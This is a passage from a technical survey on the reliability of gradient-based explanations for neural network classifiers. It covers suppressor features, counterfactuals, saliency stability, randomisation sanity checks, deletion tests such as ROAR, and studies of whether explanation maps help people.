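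The requirement seems too strong for checking models. An engineer responsible for the two sensors needs to know that the classifier will fail if the second sensor breaks, and an explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues are right that a high score for a protected attribute such as race doesn't prove discrimination, since the model may only be using it to remove race-related variation from another feature. But an auditor would still want to know that the model depends on race, to investigate why.

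The property also causes problems when features interact. In the example by Gjølbye and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ have no association with the class on their own either, because s₁ is positive equally often in both classes. Taken literally, the property would rule out giving importance to any of the three features. It would also rule out the pixels of the shapes in the XOR images, because each is bright equally often in both classes. But Clark and colleagues count highlighting these pixels as correct, because they built the classes from those pixels.

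One could instead count a feature as relevant if it helps to predict the class in combination with others, but suppressors also meet that criterion. In the two-sensor example, when x₁ = 1.5, the class is +1 if x₂ = 0.5 and −1 if x₂ = 2.5. Distinguishing a suppressor from a feature that interacts with others therefore requires knowing how the data arose, which researchers know for artificial data but users rarely know for real data.

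### One pattern instead of separate scores

Part of the difficulty is that each feature gets its own score, although a model can respond only to a combination of features. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, ask instead for one coordinated pattern across all the inputs that reproduces the prediction. Their example is the model f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where f = 2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution of 1. These are correct shares of the output, but moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves f unchanged. The gradient, (1, −1), gives a direction that does change f.

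For nonlinear models, they combine gradients from the whole training set. If zᵢ are the n training inputs and μ is their mean, they compute

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(zᵢ)∇f(zᵢ)ᵀ

and take M^½(x − μ), scaled to length one, as the explanation of x. The matrix M is large in directions where the output is sensitive on average, and slopes of opposite sign don't cancel in it. The explanation therefore emphasises the ways in which this case differs from the average that the model responds to strongly.

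For the two-sensor model at (1.5, 0.5), the explanation is (0.71, −0.71). The suppressor's entry is still as large in magnitude as that of x₁. But the explanation is correct and easy to understand if both entries are read together as a single pattern, in which the first reading is high compared with the second.

Hui and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern tropical Pacific. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated years from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified model of the tropical ocean and atmosphere. The table gives the scores for a convolutional network's ten-month forecast of the most extreme El Niño in the test data.

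| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient outer product | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Sensitivity compares the slope along the pattern with the steepest slope, so the gradient scores 1 by definition. Attribution measures how well the part of the input along the pattern reproduces the difference between this forecast and one for an average state. Robustness measures how similar the explanations of similar inputs are, and coherence measures how smooth the pattern is across the map.

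These scores favour the new method because Hui and colleagues chose them to match the qualities they wanted. Integrated gradients does badly partly because the scores treat the shares it assigns to features as a direction. The new method's advantage over the plain gradient also depends on the network. For a fully connected network, the new method's attribution score was 0.90 and the gradient's was 0.87.

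The more valuable experiment changed the simulated ocean itself. Hui and colleagues started from ten ordinary states, nudged each towards the El Niño pattern over three months, and let the simulation run freely for ten more. Nine of the ten runs ended with a temperature anomaly between 4.33°C and 4.59°C, close to the original event's 4.45°C, and the other reached 3.16°C. They also tried to produce La Niña, the corresponding cooling. All nine completed runs ended between −1.86°C and −1.46°C, short of the original event's −2.14°C, and the plain gradient worked about as well. A simple average of the conditions before the strongest events also worked about as well, and it needs no neural network.

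This is direct evidence that a pattern taken from a network can matter in the system that produced the data, and none of the image experiments provides comparable evidence. However, it comes from a simulation, and even there, part of the pattern was not typical of real events. Ocean currents made up more than half of the El Niño pattern by squared size, but they only weakly resembled the currents that preceded the strongest events, with a similarity of 0.33, where 1 is identical. The researchers also chose nudges that avoided unusual combinations of variables, which helped keep the ocean states plausible. Simply moving an input along an explanation does not include this safeguard.

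### Small changes in many features

Suppose an image has 256 pixels with values from −1 to 1, and a linear score gives each pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.05 in its favourable direction changes the score by

256 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.28.

If the score was −0.6, the class probability rises from 0.35 to 0.66 and the label flips, although no pixel has changed by more than 2.5% of its range. A person would probably see no difference. An input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it is called an adversarial example.

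Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.08, because most of the effects would cancel if each pixel moved up or down by 0.05 at random. A classifier can therefore be reliable on noisy images and still be easy to fool. More features make it easier to fool. With 150,528 pixel values and the same weights, moving each value by 0.0001 changes the score by 1.5.

The gradient describes the model correctly in this example, since these tiny changes do flip the label. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what an image of the other class looks like. The edited digits in the 2010 experiment did gain recognisable strokes, probably because a Parzen surrogate builds its explanation vectors from real training images, a restriction that the gradient of a neural network does not have.

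### When gradients follow the data

Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images are thought to lie near the data manifold, a curved surface much smaller than the space of all images. Moving along the manifold changes one realistic image into another, for example by thickening a stroke, while moving off it produces an image that would not occur in the data.

If the training data lie on a surface within the input space, they may not determine the model's slope in directions that leave that surface. Suppose two features are always equal, so that all the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁. The scores 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then agree on every case. But raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 0.5. Only about 4% of the squared length of the second score's gradient, (3, −2), lies along the line. The rest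 describes how the model responds to inputs that never occur.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used generative networks to estimate the manifold for several kinds of images. Explanations that followed the manifold more closely tended to look more meaningful to people. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients followed it more closely than the plain gradient did, and adversarial training also made explanations follow it more closely.

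*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a reason. It shows that gradients lie approximately along the manifold if the model is less sensitive to steps away from it than to steps along it. In the example, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has this property and 3x₁ − 2x₂ does not. This supports changing how a model is trained if the goal is gradients that suggest realistic edits. Projecting an existing model's gradient onto the manifold is riskier, because it would turn (3, −2) into (0.5, 0.5) and hide the model's sensitivity to steps off the manifold.

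A gradient also doesn't have to follow the data to be correct. In the two-sensor example, all cases lie on two parallel lines, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1, and the gradient of the perfect classifier is at right angles to both. Following it from (1.5, 0.5) crosses a gap with no cases and arrives at (0.5, 1.5), a possible negative case in which the interference d is 1.5. Changing only the class of the original case, so that y is −1 and d is still 0.5, would instead have given the readings (−0.5, 0.5).

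### The nearest case with another label

A counterfactual explanation shows what to change by giving a specific altered input that receives another label, usually the closest such input. This avoids some of the gradient's failures. For the earlier score s = x₁² + x₂ − 1 at (0, 0), the gradient's entry for x₁ is zero, so following the gradient means raising x₂ by 1 to reach the decision boundary. But the nearest boundary points, (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), are only 0.87 away, so x₁ does matter. At (3, 0.5), the gradient of p almost vanishes, but there is still a nearest boundary point, at about (1.14, −0.31).

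When the boundary is close and nearly flat, the two approaches agree. From (1, 0.5), the boundary is 0.245 away following the gradient and 0.244 away by the shortest route.

Counterfactuals share the other problems in this section. Which boundary point is closest depends on the units of the features, just as the steepest direction does. An adversarial example meets the definition of a counterfactual explanation, so the definition must also require the altered case to be realistic. Counterfactuals can also change suppressors. In the two-sensor example, the boundary point nearest to (1.5, 0.5) is (1, 1), and moving there changes x₂ as much as x₁. Wilming and colleagues find that the nearest counterfactual changes the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

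A counterfactual also describes a change in the model's output, not in the real-world outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour may change the model's prediction, but it does not change the patient's genes.

Baehrens and colleagues named distances to the decision boundary as future work for flat classifiers such as nearest neighbours. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In their example with k = 1, changing 13 of the 784 black-or-white pixels in a handwritten digit changes its label from "four" to "nine".

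The difficulty depends on how one measures distance. With Euclidean distance and k = 1, the inputs that are closer to a given positive example than to any negative one form a region with flat sides. Computers can quickly find the nearest point of such a region using standard methods. To explain a negative case, one can find this point for each positive example and keep the one closest to the case.

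For larger k, one has to consider sets of examples. With k = 5 and 500 examples of each class, there are about 2.6 trillion ways to choose three positive examples that must be close and two negative ones that may be close. If k is fixed, the time is polynomial in the size of the data, but it grows very fast with k. Barceló and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable.

The problem is harder if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, or the number of yes-or-no features that change. Deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is then NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. A user might still prefer these distances, since advice to change as few features as possible is easier to act on than advice to change all of them slightly.

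In practice, for k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to find explanations in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, even for the NP-hard problems. But the closest counterfactual may still look wrong to a person. The altered four only has to be nearer to some stored nine than to any stored four, which it can be without looking much like a nine.

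## How can one test whether a gradient explanation is reliable?

A program that differentiates a model correctly returns the exact gradient. This is easy to check by raising a feature slightly, lowering it slightly, dividing the difference in output by the distance between the two feature values, and comparing the result with the gradient. Doubts about a gradient explanation must therefore concern something other than the accuracy of the derivative.

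Someone who asks whether a gradient explanation is reliable may want to know whether a nearly identical case would get a similar explanation, whether the explanation depends on what the model learned from its training data, whether removing the highlighted features would change the prediction, or whether seeing the explanation helps anyone make better decisions. These questions need separate tests, and an explanation can pass some and fail others.

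### Stability under small changes

Suppose a classifier labels two almost identical scans as malignant, but the gradient highlights a different area in each. Both maps can be correct, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Each map measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the maps differ because that sensitivity changes between the two inputs.

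The difference can still be harmful. If the scanner's noise can change the input enough to produce the other map, a doctor who used the map to choose where to take a biopsy would be relying partly on chance.

How much the gradient can change depends on the model's curvature. If f is the output and H its matrix of second derivatives, moving from x to x + δ changes the gradient by

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

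Let K be the largest curvature in absolute value, in any direction, on the line between the two points. H can then stretch δ by a factor of at most K at each point, so

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖.

The gradients at two nearby points differ by at most the largest curvature between them times the distance. The gradient can still change a lot when the output barely changes. For example, the score s = x₁ + 0.01 sin(300x₁) is a straight line with a small ripple. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.0105, the score rises by only about 0.01, but its slope falls from 4 to −2. The largest curvature is 900, so the bound allows the slope to change by up to 9.45, and the actual change is 6.

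The bound is hard to use for a real network because K is difficult to compute. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, assume that such a constant exists but describe it as generally intractable to compute for deep networks. In practice, one has to compare explanations at nearby inputs instead.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. The network's labels stayed the same, and its confidence hardly changed.

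An overlap of 30% is much higher than chance. A photograph of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The result is therefore a good reason not to interpret single pixels, but a weaker reason to distrust a map's general outline. The maps shifted far more when the researchers searched for changes that would disturb the explanation instead of choosing them at random.

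They attribute this fragility partly to the number of features. Their simplest example is a model S = g(w·x), in which a small change δ alters every entry of the gradient by the relative amount

w·δ × g″(w·x)/g′(w·x).

If each pixel moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. But in this example the gradient is always g′ times w, so all its entries grow or shrink by the same factor and their ranking never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which would remove the effect completely. A network needs several units that respond differently to the same change in the input for the ranking to change.

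Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images so that their explanations resembled a map chosen in advance. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat, with a change to the dog's image that a person could hardly see. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The label never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by around 0.001. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model can also be built to give misleading explanations.

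These deliberate changes matter most when someone has a motive to influence the explanation. For ordinary users, the experiment with random noise is more relevant.

### What smoothing achieves

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. They replace the rectifier, whose slope jumps at zero, with the softplus function,

(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βu)),

which rounds off the corner at u = 0. A smaller β gives a rounder corner. They prove that the direction of the gradient then changes by at most β times a constant times the distance between the two inputs, where the constant depends on the network's weights. The distance here is the length of the shortest path along which the output stays constant, and this path can be much longer than the straight line. Two images can therefore look almost the same and still be far apart in the sense that matters for the bound.

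The earlier two-unit network, with the score 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows the effect.

| Function in each unit | Gradient at (1.99, 2) | Gradient at (2.01, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | (1, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1.81, 0.19) | (3.19, −1.19) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (2.44, −0.54) | (2.46, −0.55) |

The jump almost disappears with β = 1, the value that Dombrowski and colleagues found to work well in practice. But as with SmoothGrad, the gradient now belongs to a different function. At (1, 2), well away from the edge, the true gradient is (1, 1), while the smoothed one is (1.69, 0.07), which makes x₂ look almost irrelevant.

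For a network with a single unit, softplus smoothing is the same as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. For deeper networks, the two methods only give similar-looking maps. Softplus needs one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, smoothing restored the original explanation of an altered image. Both methods were also much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed versions, even when the search for image changes accounted for the smoothing.

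### Stable explanations can be uninformative

A method that gives every pixel the same importance gets a perfect stability score, even though it doesn't show which pixels matter. This problem arises in practice with ERIG, a method by Myana and colleagues that modifies integrated gradients by converting the squared gradients at each step of the path into weights that add up to one. A temperature setting controls how equal the weights are. Raising it makes the map change less under small changes to the input, but at very high temperatures the map no longer separates important pixels from unimportant ones.

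They measured stability on 100 photographs by changing each one slightly in 50 random ways and recording the largest change in the map. The table gives their results for ResNet101, an image classifier, and lower values are better in every column. IDGI is another variant of integrated gradients that uses squared gradients.

| Method | Largest change in the map | Largest relative change | Deletion test |
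|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.514 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.321 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 | 0.327 |

ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by the absolute measure, but only about 28 times as stable by the relative measure, which divides the change in the map by the size of the map and the change in the image by the size of the image. Much of the larger figure therefore probably reflects the small numbers in ERIG's maps. SmoothGrad is more stable than integrated gradients by one measure and less stable by the other. Stability scores should be relative, or computed after scaling all maps to the same size.

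IDGI does slightly better than ERIG on the deletion test despite being far less stable. Myana and colleagues caution that stability alone does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

Clark and colleagues showed with their benchmark that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce plausible maps without using the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests to detect explanation methods that do the same in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

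One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the output layer down to the input. If an explanation depends on what the network learned, it should change considerably. The other test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This second network can do no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of one trained on the true labels.

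Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to a large photograph classifier and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM sums the coarse feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on every network because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

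Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of the pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore shows up in the map even if the gradient is noise. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could easily accept an explanation from a network that had learned nothing useful.

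Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one layer that applies the same 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes the results through rectifiers and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of units differs there. An outline in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use the outline.

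### Criticism of the randomisation tests

The correct saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may be similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may do the same. A method can therefore fail a sanity check that compares the two maps because of the images, not because it ignores the model.

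They built tasks without this problem. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation and from the plain gradient highlighted the object that mattered for each trained network and differed visibly from the maps for a random network.

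This shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore what a network has learned. But the evidence is mainly example maps that the reader compares by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The method's other fault also remains, since its results are not derivatives of the score and can have the wrong sign.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

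(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two identical maps give 1. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero and give a value close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the model and printed new random numbers each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to noise instead of to a close connection with the weights.

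Their other objection concerns networks in which only the upper layers are random. Such a network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper layers. If φ does not respond to some pixel, neither does the output, whatever g is. A correct explanation must therefore give that pixel zero relevance both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must stay partly alike. In one example, LRP gave little relevance to the surface of a lake in both maps. Skip connections make the maps more alike because they carry signals around the random layer. In a network with skip connections, the researchers randomised one layer and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

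Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which covers parts of an image with a blurred copy and records how the output changes. On the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about unresponsive pixels rests on logic and holds regardless of that interest.

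This defence doesn't fully work for guided backpropagation, because its maps still barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the lower layers as well in their final step. Yona and Greenfeld's objection is a better defence against that result.

The randomisation test is of little use for the plain gradient, whether the gradient passes or fails. If the gradient stays the same when the weights change, the model's response to small input changes has also stayed the same, so the gradient is still correct. The test is more useful for methods that alter the backward pass, since nothing guarantees that their output follows the model.

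### What happens when features are removed

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour at inputs that may be unlike any the model has seen. For example, the two earlier scores, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂, agree on every real case because the two features are always equal. At (1, 1) both scores are 1. Replacing x₂ with 0 gives the input (1, 0), which never occurs, and there the first score falls to 0.5 while the second rises to 3. The test correctly measures what each model does at (1, 0), but this is little evidence of how either model handles real cases.

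The same problem affects images. If blacking out a patch lowers the output, the patch may have contained evidence for the class, or the black square itself may have caused the drop.

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every image with an explanation method, removes a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share removed, to average out chance differences between runs. Because the new network is trained on altered images, such images are no longer unfamiliar when its accuracy is measured. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

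*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did little better in this test than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar experiment on small photographs. When pixels were removed according to the rankings from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to SHAP), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods identified pixels whose removal did lower accuracy.

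The first group may have scored worse because its highlighted pixels were scattered, not because the original network did not use them. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a new network can use them to fill in scattered gaps, but not a solid block. The same experiment supports this explanation, because blurring InputIBA's maps raised its score to about the level of Grad-CAM, even though blurring adds no information about the network. The test therefore favours smooth maps, which puts a plain gradient, with its scattered bright pixels, at a disadvantage.

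Redundant features cause the same difficulty in a simpler form. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all copies of a piece of information have been removed. If two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal and a model uses only x₁, a correct explanation ranks x₁ first. Removing x₁ and retraining doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model uses x₂.

*GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR evaluates a series of retrained models, so it indicates whether a method finds the key features of a data set, not whether it explains a particular model. In the earlier example with two sensors, the classifier depends equally on x₁ and on the suppressor x₂. A model retrained without x₂ is right in 84% of cases, and one retrained without x₁ in only 50%. ROAR would therefore favour an explanation that ranks x₁ first, although the gradient of the original model correctly ranks them equally.

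A deletion test without retraining is thus closer to the user's question about a given model, but it needs a better way to remove features. Poolpol and colleagues compared several ways in a breast MRI study. They trained a vision transformer to classify scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using 1,022 scans of single breasts. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. They then removed image patches in the order given by each of seven explanation methods, recording the model's average confidence as they went.

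They replaced patches with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values lay ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of the test scans. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch instead of processing a substitute. The table shows average confidence, where lower is better, for a random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

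| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best explanation is hardly distinguishable from a random order. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, since even the random order gives a value near one third, the result of guessing among three classes. With attention masking, removing random patches does much less damage, and the advantage of a good explanation becomes clear.

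Two of Poolpol and colleagues' conclusions go somewhat beyond these numbers. Methods perform about as well as random masking when patches are replaced with black, but they extend this finding to fixed-intensity replacement in general. With white patches, the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and the random order do not overlap. They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed, although the same two methods lead under all four procedures and change places by less than the margin of error. The results better support the conclusion that a poor removal procedure can hide real differences, so every deletion test should include a random order for comparison.

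The study did not include the plain gradient. Attention masking works only for transformers, but for other classifiers one can replace patches with blurred or otherwise plausible content, which reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Agreement between methods cannot replace any of these tests. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

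### Do explanations help people?

An explanation could pass every earlier test and still be useless to the person reading it. The most direct way to test whether explanations help is to give people a task, show explanations to only some of them, and compare how well the two groups do. Judging whether a particular prediction is wrong and noticing that a model relies on a feature it should ignore are two tasks well suited to gradient maps.

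Opinions about maps are much easier to collect than results on such tasks, but they are weaker evidence. The students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues, for example, placed more trust in the less accurate networks. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, but warn that clinicians mainly want to see whether a map matches plausible signs of disease. A map that marks a tumour will look right to a radiologist even if the decision depended on something else.

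The controlled experiment by Suermondt and Cooper measured performance, but with a program that always ranked the correct diagnosis first. A study of gradient maps needs to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Without maps, participants accept 85% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, so they judge 76% of all cases correctly. With maps, they accept 95% of the correct predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. Their overall score rises to 78%, but they catch only 10% of the model's errors, down from 40%.

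Such a study also needs a group that sees maps that look convincing but don't depend on the model, such as the output of an edge detector. If this group does as well as the group that sees real gradient maps, the benefit comes from having something to look at, not from information about the model.

One could use the images that Yona and Greenfeld built to test whether people notice what a model relies on. Participants would see maps from either the network that names the digit or the one that names the added shape, without being told which, and would have to decide what the network uses. An edge detector marks both the digit and the shape in either case, so people who saw only its output could only guess.
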